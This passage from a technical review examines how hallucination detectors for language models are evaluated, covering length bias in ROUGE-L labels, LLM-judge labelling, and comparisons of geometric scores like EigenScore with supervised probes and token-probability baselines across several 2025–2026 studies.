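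Averaging over tokens also fails to remove the effect of length from simpler scores. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025, *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*) tested Llama-3.1-8B on translation, summarization and school mathematics. Uncertainty based on the probability of the whole answer rose with length, because a longer answer's probability is the product of more numbers below 1. But perplexity and mean token entropy, which both average over tokens, fell with length. Dahlem and colleagues saw a similar overcorrection in GPT-2, where dividing one eigenvalue by the square root of the length changed its correlation with length from 0.78 to −0.61.

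### How length enters the labels

Many of these experiments use ROUGE-L to decide whether an answer is correct. If the longest shared sequence has c words, the answer has n words and the reference has r, the usual version of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2c / (n + r)

Every extra word increases n and lowers the score. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a model that answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813", so the score is 2/13, or 0.15. The paper uses a cut-off of 0.3, so the answer is labelled a hallucination. At that cut-off, any answer of six or more words fails if the reference is a single word. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against a reference of "24 episodes" and passes.

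Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, also found that ROUGE-L favors short answers. Its recall, c/r, does not depend on the length of the answer, but a model scored on recall alone could get full marks by listing several answers, as long as one is right.

### What a shared bias does to AUROC

Random labelling errors are fairly harmless for comparing detectors. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the score, the formula that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

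measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(true AUROC − 0.5)

When a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same.

Labelling errors that depend on answer length can change the ranking of detection scores. Suppose a test has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. A score that measures only length has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose all 50 long correct answers are mislabelled as wrong. The 50 answers still labelled correct are all short, while 100 of the 150 labelled wrong are long. The length score's AUROC rises to 0.83, and that of a score that falls with length drops to 0.17.

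Santilli and colleagues prove that the same distortion can come from any property that affects both the score and the labelling errors. Unusual words, for example, may raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the overlap with the reference answer. Their experiments covered four models, four question sets and seven ways of labelling. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive under labels based on word overlap or embeddings, but came last under labels from LLM judges.

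They didn't test geometric scores, but the bias may have helped EigenScore in its original evaluation, which also used ROUGE-L. EigenScore had no consistent lead on TriviaQA, where most answers have one or two words and length can hardly vary. Its AUROC on CoQA also rose when Chen and colleagues made the ROUGE-L cut-off stricter, which marks more long answers as wrong. Both results fit the length explanation, although longer answers also leave more room for sampled answers to really disagree.

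### Geometric scores under an LLM judge

*The Illusion of Progress* tests this by labeling the same answers twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. For each question, the researchers sampled one answer at a temperature of 0.1 to label and ten at a temperature of 1.0 to measure disagreement.

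The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three question sets, for prompts without example answers (zero-shot). The paper calls the Hidden Score LogDet.

| Score | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
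| Hidden Score | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Answer length is the best detector for both models under ROUGE labels, while semantic entropy is the best under the judge's labels. Switching from ROUGE to the judge's labels lowers EigenScore's performance by 0.077 with Llama and 0.161 with Mistral. The Hidden Score's performance falls by 0.025 and 0.134, respectively, which leaves it close to chance.

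The paper calculates its percentages by dividing each drop by the lower score instead of the original one, which makes the drops look larger. With Mistral on Natural Questions, perplexity's score fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This drop of 0.268 is 31% of the original score, but the paper reports 45.9%.

ROUGE labels were least reliable for Mistral because the model often gave long answers despite the instruction to be brief. On Natural Questions, only 7.8% of its answers were correct according to ROUGE, compared with 39.0% according to the judge. When the researchers added five short example answers to the prompt, the ROUGE figure rose to 20.9% and the judge's fell slightly, to 35.8%. The examples changed the format of Mistral's answers without making them more accurate. EigenScore's performance also dropped less between the two sets of labels, by 0.066 with Mistral and 0.015 with Llama.

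EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so length alone accounts for roughly 70% to 80% of its variation. Semantic entropy's correlations with length were 0.44 and 0.63. The Hidden Score's were only −0.19 and 0.31, so its weak results have some other cause.

Length remained useful under the judge's labels. These are the mean AUROCs with example answers in the prompt:

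| Score | Answers needed | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Score | 1 | 0.648 | 0.641 |
| Length of the answer | 1 | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 10 | 0.746 | 0.694 |
| Mean length | 10 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.773 | 0.732 |

The length of a single answer beats the Hidden Score on both models, with or without examples in the prompt. The mean length of ten answers is slightly worse than EigenScore with Llama and slightly better with Mistral. A user who has already sampled ten answers therefore gains little, if anything, from using the answers' hidden states.

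Refusals may partly explain why answer length predicts the hallucination labels. The judge labels refusals as hallucinations, and "I don't have enough information" is longer than most short answers. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused to answer 692 of the Natural Questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers labeled as hallucinations on that dataset. But Mistral refused only 117, and its mean answer length still had an AUROC of 0.683 there.

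None of the 216 AUROCs in the paper's full tables is below 0.5, so the researchers probably reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way. If so, the Hidden Score was close to chance in the zero-shot tests even though they used the labels to choose its direction.

The researchers also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without changing the facts. On Natural Questions, the AUROC under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. The score they used was probably perplexity, which has the same starting AUROC. The gain shows how easily a score can appear to detect hallucinations when both the score and the labels depend on length.

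### When length is a real sign of error

Defenders of these scores could reply that wrong answers really are longer, so a detector should respond to length. Longer passages are more likely to contain an error partly because they have more sentences that could be wrong. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing an error, 23% of five-sentence passages contain at least one, compared with 64% of 20-sentence passages.

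Biased labels can't explain all the evidence either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) graded answers by comparing only the final number or option letter with the reference. That rule ignores output length, but length still reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark. Length was most informative for a model with no reasoning training. It may predict errors partly because a model that reaches its limit of 32,768 tokens before answering produces a very long output and no correct answer.

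Hard questions could produce both longer reasoning and more errors, so *ShorterBetter* (2025) compares right and wrong answers to the same problem. Two small reasoning models each answered 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems with both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other.

The relationship between answer length and correctness varies by model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divides each model's answers to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 93.3% in its best groups and 44.4% in the group with the longest answers. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy on its longest answers was 84.4%, only a few points below its best. *U-Space* (2026) reports that wrong reasoning traces were longer on all four of its benchmarks. The median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79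 times as long as the median correct trace, but the lengths of wrong and correct traces overlapped substantially.

The effect of length also depends on the task. Vashurin and colleagues found that as length increased, accuracy fell on school mathematics problems, the quality of news summaries rose slightly, and the quality of translations hardly changed. The task may also explain why Santilli and colleagues found that length came last under LLM judges, since they asked for one complete sentence. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for the briefest possible answer, so extra words there may have been a better sign of the model's uncertainty.

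Length is therefore a real sign of error in some settings, but this does little to justify a geometric score that mostly tracks length. Counting tokens takes almost no computation and works on closed models. A score that depends on length will also be unreliable wherever length is a poor sign of error.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Dahlem and colleagues use a **length-controlled AUROC** to measure how well a score separates hallucinated from correct answers beyond what length explains. They sort the answers into groups of similar length. Within each group, they fit a straight line that predicts the score from length, subtract the prediction and compute an AUROC from the remainder. They then average the AUROCs, weighting each group by its number of pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. Suppose a group of short answers has 10 hallucinated and 40 correct answers and an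 AUROC of 0.70, and a group of long answers has 45 hallucinated and 5 correct answers and an AUROC of 0.60. The weights are 10 × 40 = 400 and 45 × 5 = 225, so the length-controlled AUROC is 0.66.

In a sample of 900 answers, length alone had an AUROC of 0.56 on TruthfulQA, 0.74 on MedHallu and 0.96 on HaluEval. Controlling for length brings this to about 0.5 by design. It also lowered the AUROC of other scores by up to 0.28. The AUROC of hidden-state features typically fell by about 0.09, while that of next-token entropy barely changed. The table shows the AUROC of LLM-Check's two scores on two small models after length control.

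| Model | Score | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | MedHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Hidden Score | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| | Attention Score | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Pythia-160M | Hidden Score | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| | Attention Score | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Some signal remains, and the Hidden Score does better here than in *The Illusion of Progress*. But these figures are optimistic, because Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to choose each score's direction. The models also processed answers supplied by the benchmarks instead of generating their own. The HaluEval figures are the least certain because nearly all the useful comparisons come from medium-length answers. Very few of HaluEval's short answers are hallucinations, while about 99% of the longest quarter are.

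Controlling for length also removes any real information that length carries about errors. A length-controlled AUROC of 0.65 therefore shows that the score adds information beyond length, but it is not an estimate of the AUROC a detector would reach in use.

Vashurin and colleagues try to keep the real part of the relationship. They fit one line that predicts the uncertainty score from length and, for tasks where length affects quality, a second line that predicts quality. The corrected score is

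uncertainty − predicted uncertainty − predicted quality

If longer answers tend to be worse, subtracting their lower predicted quality raises their uncertainty scores again. The correction improved several scores based on token probabilities, though Vashurin and colleagues didn't test it on geometric scores. The first line can be fitted without labels, but the second, which predicts quality, needs reference answers, so a score with the full correction is no longer label-free.

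Both methods rely on answers that happen to differ in length. *U-Space* instead changes the length by adding text with no new information to a model's reasoning, while keeping the question and final answer fixed. Some uncertainty estimates rose and others fell, which the paper attributes to how each estimate combines values across tokens. The same experiment would be a good test for a log-determinant, because any change in the score would come from the added text, not from whether the answer is true.

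### How far to trust the judge

*The Illusion of Progress* supports its choice of judge with 200 of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, which three people checked by hand. The judge and ROUGE both had a recall of 0.957, but the judge's precision was 0.736 and ROUGE's was 0.401. The abstract correctly describes ROUGE as having high recall and very low precision, but the discussion contradicts the paper's own table by saying that ROUGE has high precision and misses many hallucinations.

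According to the appendix, the researchers deliberately chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the results don't measure how often either is wrong on ordinary answers. The reported recalls don't fit this description. If the two methods disagreed on every answer, exactly one would flag each hallucination and their recalls would add up to 1, but they add up to 1.91. Either the sample included many answers on which they agreed, or the table contains an error.

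Santilli and colleagues provide better evidence for using a judge. They drew 450 questions at random from three datasets, and four people rated each of the model's answers. Labels from a prompted LLM judge and from AlignScore agreed with the human ratings more closely than the other automatic labels. Other text-similarity measures don't clearly improve on ROUGE. In the zero-shot tests in *The Illusion of Progress*, BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC and UniEval all had a lower AUROC than ROUGE when compared with an LLM judge's labels.

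Judges can also share biases with detectors. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same language model labels the answers and helps compute the uncertainty score, its mistakes may make the detector look better than it is. Semantic entropy could benefit in a milder way, because it uses a language model to decide which answers mean the same thing. If that model and the judge misread the same paraphrases, the judge's labels may slightly exaggerate semantic entropy's lead over EigenScore, which makes no such comparison.

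*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found that noisy labels reduce detectors' measured performance, even when the mistakes are unbiased. A judge's accuracy can change with the model, the prompt and the task, so Santilli and colleagues recommend checking the judge against human ratings before using it on a new dataset. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, comparing the final answer with the reference makes a judge unnecessary.

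## Comparisons with supervised probes and sampling baselines

Papers that propose a new detector usually test competing detectors too, and small choices about layers, prompts or labels can put the competing detectors at a disadvantage. Several studies from 2026 instead compare families of detectors on the same answers. Supervised probes usually perform best in these studies, at least when the test questions resemble the training questions.

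### A control that never runs the model

*PARALLAX* compares 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B using six datasets, and a few of those methods on 11 other models. It also introduces DRIFT, a supervised probe that uses the differences between hidden states at four layers.

According to the paper, four of the six datasets place a prepared correct answer and hallucination in the prompt, so a detector could do well by recognizing how the hallucinations are worded. To measure this, the researchers built a control that never runs the language model. It represents each answer by its word counts, giving rare words more weight, and computes the cosine similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

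The published formula can't be the whole procedure, because it takes both answers of a pair as input and would give them the same score. The researchers probably compared each answer with the reference. If so, the control had access to the correct answer, which a real detector would not have. Other evidence still supports the warning about HaluEval. Answer length alone reached 0.96 on that dataset in tests by Dahlem and colleagues, and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions.

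The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. P(True) scores come from asking the model whether its answer is correct, and activation variance measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
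| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| INSIDE (EigenScore) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| SAPLMA (supervised) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT (supervised) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The researchers base their main conclusions on RAGTruth and HaluBench because they describe both as free of prepared answers. On HaluBench, the two supervised probes score far higher than INSIDE, HaloScope and SelfCheckGPT. SAPLMA's mean AUROC across all 12 models is 0.879, compared with 0.557 for SelfCheckGPT. On RAGTruth, nearly every method scores close to chance, whether or not it uses labels.

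### Contradictions in PARALLAX

The summary of *PARALLAX* reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table gives 0.78 for activation variance. Whichever is correct, the activation variance result is hard to interpret. The method feeds the variances to a classifier trained on labels, which should learn whether high or low variance signals a hallucination. But its AUROC on TruthfulQA is 0.27, as if the classifier had learned the reverse.

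According to the appendix, all generation used a temperature of 0, at which a model gives essentially the same answer every time. Ten identical answers have no spread, so INSIDE would give every question nearly the same score. This could explain why its AUROC is exactly 0.50 on four of the six datasets. SelfCheckGPT would fail for the same reason. But activation variance would also be zero for every question, which doesn't fit the high scores reported for it. Either the appendix is wrong or the methods used different samples, and until the researchers clarify which, the INSIDE results are very weak evidence against EigenScore.

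*PARALLAX* did not test HaloScope fairly either. Its version uses the reconstruction error, the part of the hidden state that the main directions of variation leave out, whereas the original uses the projection onto those directions. It also omits the classifier that the original trains on pseudo-labels.

On HaluBench, the text-similarity control scores 0.77 in the table but about 0.50 in a figure. If 0.77 is correct, many of the hallucinations can be detected from wording alone, and part of SAPLMA's higher score of 0.91 could come from wording too.

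*PARALLAX* describes HaluBench's answers as freely generated and labelled by an automated judge, but it lists a single set of labels with exactly 250 passes and 250 failures. If each of the 12 models had written its own answers, they would be unlikely to all get exactly half right, so they were probably reading the same supplied answers. The same is probably true of RAGTruth, because its human labels belong to answers written by older models. On both datasets, Llama-3.3-70B seems to have been reading another model's text, which leaves little signal for a score based on its own uncertainty.

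DRIFT's reported accuracy also varies within the paper. On MedHallu, its AUROC is 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in an appendix. On HaluBench, the 95% confidence interval is 0.889 to 0.938, about as wide as all 500 answers would give. The 100 answers set aside for testing would give an interval more than twice as wide, so the figures may come from cross-validation over the whole dataset instead of the test set.

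### Answers from the tested model

In the OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues avoid one of these problems by having each model write its own answers. GPT-4o-mini labels the answers as correct, hallucinated or abstaining, and the researchers drop the abstentions. They use 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The sampling methods all use the same five additional answers per question. The benchmark covers question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and tool use, in which the model has to call a software function correctly.

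The table gives mean AUROCs over two Llama and two Qwen3 models, calculated from the published results for each scenario.

| Scenario | Perplexity | Lexical similarity | EigenScore | HaloScope | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Retrieved documents (RAGTruth) | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Summarization | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
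| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Code | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Tool use | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

SAPLMA comes first everywhere except code, where EigenScore matches it. Summaries are difficult for every method in the table. Tool calls are much easier for SAPLMA, perhaps because they have a fixed format and the same kinds of error recur.

Access to hidden states doesn't guarantee better detection. On Llama-3.2-3B, the methods that use internal states average 0.659 over all datasets, compared with 0.665 for those that use token probabilities. Lexical similarity, which uses the same samples but no hidden states, has a higher overall average than EigenScore on all four models. The hidden states therefore seem to add nothing here, at least in the final layer that this version of EigenScore uses.

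SAPLMA's AUROC on RAGTruth is between 0.70 and 0.78 here, compared with 0.46 in *PARALLAX*. The most likely reason is that Li and colleagues took only the prompts from RAGTruth and collected new answers and labels. The conclusion that internal states reveal almost nothing about errors in retrieval-based answers therefore looks too strong.

The two benchmarks agree much better on TruthfulQA. With Llama-3.3-70B, Li and colleagues report 0.59 for EigenScore, 0.54 for HaloScope and 0.81 for SAPLMA. *PARALLAX* reports 0.59, 0.51 and 0.75. The versions of the methods differ, so the close match for EigenScore may be partly luck, but SAPLMA scores much higher than the other two methods in both studies.

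OpenHalDet's figures for label-free methods are probably somewhat too high. None of the published AUROCs is below 0.5, which suggests that the researchers reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way. Reversal inflates the figures most when the test set is tiny. All 17 published AUROCs for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA are multiples of 1/128, as they would be if there were 64 ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one and ties counted as half. The test set could therefore have eight answers of each kind. If it does, a score with no predictive value would average 0.62 after reversal, and the differences between methods on that dataset mean very little.

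Neither benchmark includes LLM-Check's Hidden Score or Attention Score. The SinkProbe study is still the most direct comparison for the Attention Score, which scored 0.10 to 0.22 lower than the supervised attention probe on Mistral-Nemo.

### A test that sampling cannot pass

The largest published gap between probes and EigenScore comes from a test on which EigenScore could not have done well. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, quantized (stored with fewer bits per weight, here four) so that they fit on a cheap graphics card. Each of the four datasets had 400 supplied answers, half true and half false.

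A linear probe on the best layer had an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000, while EigenScore's was between 0.433 and 0.529. But the probe reads the supplied answer, whereas EigenScore depends only on ten new answers to the same question. If a question comes with one true and one false answer, both get scores from the same distribution, so the expected AUROC is 0.5 however well EigenScore measures uncertainty. Aiersilan attributes the result to this test design, not to a weakness of sampling.

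The probes' highest scores are also questionable. The probes scored 0.998 on HaluEval, but answer length alone does nearly as well there, so this result is weak evidence about whether the models know the facts. On a synthetic dataset, the probes scored 1.000 for two of the three models. This dataset draws on 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, with one true and one false statement for each. That makes 156 statements, but the dataset has 400, so it must reuse many facts, and some test statements probably also appeared in the training data.

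The TruthfulQA results are harder to dismiss because the probes reached 0.904 to 0.925. However, *PARALLAX* reports only 0.656 for SAPLMA on the same dataset with the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, also stored in four bits. Aiersilan reports the best layer for each dataset, which inflates the result slightly but can't explain a gap of more than 0.25. Differences in the prompts and in the choice of incorrect answers may explain more of it.

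Aiersilan also tested a single-pass score that has no trained weights. The score is the entropy of the last token's attention, averaged over the heads in one layer. Computed from the first layer, it reached AUROCs of 0.866 to 0.941 on HaluEval. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer.

This explanation is doubtful because the score comes from the first layer, and before that layer's attention, each hidden state contains information about only one token. The attention weights there can depend on which tokens the text contains and where they are, but not on whether the model represents the answer as true. The score may detect that the answer's last word also appears in the passage, or just that the answer ends in a period. On the other three datasets, the best of the three layers tested gave only 0.489 to 0.774.

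### Probes on new data

All these comparisons train and test each probe on the same dataset. But users of a deployed chatbot may ask kinds of questions that the probe wasn't trained on. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to find out how quickly they lose accuracy as the test data differ more from the training data.

The experiment used 1,800 training examples in every condition and varied their source. In the easiest condition, they came from the same dataset as the test. In the next, they came from a mixture of other datasets, some with the same task as the test. In the hardest conditions, they came from only one other dataset or only from a different task, such as training on summaries and testing on questions. The label-free baseline was the probability of the whole answer, which needs no training and so stays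 the same in every condition.

The table gives prediction rejection ratios (PRRs) for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three test sets. A PRR of 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

| Answers and method | Same dataset | Mixture of other datasets | One other dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
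| Short: SAPLMA, top layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Short: Lookback Lens | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| Short: answer probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Long: SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long: answer probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the best probe in the table scores 0.06 higher than the answer's probability when the training and test data match, but at least 0.11 lower when they don't. With Gemma-2-9B, the middle-layer probe scores lower even on matching data (0.58 against 0.64). Only one of the supervised and hybrid methods in the main comparison scored higher than the answer's probability on short answers from new data, and only in the easiest of the four shifted conditions with Llama.

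This is the strongest argument for label-free scores in any of these studies, but it supports token probabilities more than geometry, because the main comparison includes no log-determinant or other spectral score. Spectral scores have no trained weights that could become outdated, but their best layer and their sign can still change with the dataset.

On long answers, the answer's probability was no better than random with Llama and slightly worse than random with Gemma, at −0.10. Stacey and colleagues chose this baseline because it was the most competitive of the unsupervised methods they tried. The result still shouldn't be extended to every unsupervised method, because the probability of a whole long answer may mostly measure its length.

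The conclusion also depends on how correctness is measured. The table uses AlignScore, a model that checks whether the answer agrees with a reference. When an LLM judge graded the answers instead, the middle-layer probe kept more of its accuracy on short answers, with a PRR of 0.68 on matching data and 0.31 to 0.55 on other data. On long answers, its PRR still fell from 0.33 on matching data to 0.14 or less on other data.

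The direction in the hidden states that separates good answers from bad ones changes with the dataset, so a linear probe trained on the old dataset uses the wrong direction. The hidden states still contain the information, so a new linear probe trained on the new data can do well.

Some design choices help probes generalize to new tasks but make little difference when the training and test data match. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, a probe on the mean hidden state of the answer had a PRR of 0.58 on matching data, and a probe on the last token had 0.57. When the probes were trained on a different task, their PRRs fell to 0.25 and 0.09, respectively.

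Stacey and colleagues also combine the two kinds of detector. Their method measures how far each answer's hidden state lies from the training data, and relies more on the answer's probability as the distance grows. On short answers with Llama, its PRR was 0.66 on data that matched the training data and 0.57 to 0.61 on other data, which keeps most of the advantages of both. It doesn't work well on long answers, where the probability is uninformative. It also has to rank a batch of answers together, so it can't score a single answer as it arrives.

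Other studies also find that probes transfer poorly. In *PARALLAX*, a DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five datasets. Klassert found that probes for generated code can transfer between tasks but often lose accuracy on real software projects.

### One token against ten answers

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested whether the extra answers that sampling baselines draw are necessary for short factual questions. They have the model write one answer, choosing the most likely token at each step, and look at the first token that carries part of the answer. If H is the entropy of the K most likely choices for that token, the score is

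first-token confidence = 1 − H / log K

Suppose K is 2 and the choices are "Norway" and "Sweden". Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.53, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.92.

On PopQA and TriviaQA, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this score matched or slightly beat a measure of how well ten sampled answers agree in meaning. Adding that measure to the score raised the AUROC only a little.

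The result makes sense for one-word answers. If a model gives "Norway" a probability of 0.7, about seven in ten samples will be "Norway", so sampling only roughly estimates a probability the model has already computed. The shortcut should work less well when different answers begin with the same token, as "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams" do, or when one answer has several possible first words, as with "USA" and "United States".

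*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) finds that the first token of a hallucinated span is easier to detect than the later ones, and that entropy detects it best. Once a model has written the first part of a wrong name, the rest may follow with high probability. The study also finds that no score based on token probabilities works reliably at every position, which is a problem for long answers, where an error can begin anywhere.

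*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines token probabilities with agreement in meaning because the two often fail on different questions, but confident, consistent hallucinations are hard to detect even with both signals.

Gabriel and Wang didn't test EigenScore. But EigenScore and semantic entropy performed almost equally in the tests by Wang, Wei and colleagues, so first-token entropy would probably also match EigenScore on short factual questions. Any new geometric score for such questions should have to beat first-token entropy.

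### Cost, labels and accuracy

All the figures in the next table come from Li and colleagues, so the methods were compared on the same models, answers and hardware. The AUROC column gives the lowest and highest of the four models' average scores across the benchmark's datasets. The times are for up to 100 examples with Llama-3.2-3B. In self-evaluation, the model judges its own answer.

| Family | Method | Labels | Extra outputs per question | Time | Average AUROC |
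|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Perplexity | None to compute the score | 0 | 4.5 s | 0.65–0.73 |
| Model's own judgment | Self-evaluation | None to compute the score | 1 | 174 s | 0.67–0.72 |
| Sampling, text | Lexical similarity | None to compute the score | 5 | 435 s | 0.61–0.69 |
| Sampling, meaning | Semantic entropy | None to compute the score | 5 | 444 s | 0.58–0.62 |
| Sampling, hidden states | EigenScore | None to compute the score | 5 | 434 s | 0.61–0.65 |
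| Unlabelled directions | HaloScope | To choose settings and sign | 0 | 4.8 s | 0.58–0.61 |
| Supervised probe | SAPLMA | To train the probe | 0 | 4.6 s | 0.73–0.78 |

Perplexity is the obvious baseline for someone without labels. It takes about a hundredth of EigenScore's time to compute and has a higher average AUROC on all four models. LLM-Check's own timings show that its scores are also fast to compute.

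The times are only a rough guide because they seem to cover different steps for different methods. The 84 seconds listed for MIND, another probe on hidden states, include preparing those states, while SAPLMA's 4.6 seconds apparently do not. Even at 84 seconds, a probe would be about five times as fast as the sampling methods.

SAPLMA's advantage also depends on having enough labelled answers. In the small runs that Li and colleagues used for timing, it had at most 60 training examples per dataset, and its average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.77 for perplexity. The test sets in those runs had only about 20 answers each, so the exact figures are unreliable. *PARALLAX* gives a better estimate of how many labels a probe needs, because it found that SAPLMA came close to its best performance on TruthfulQA with 250 labels.
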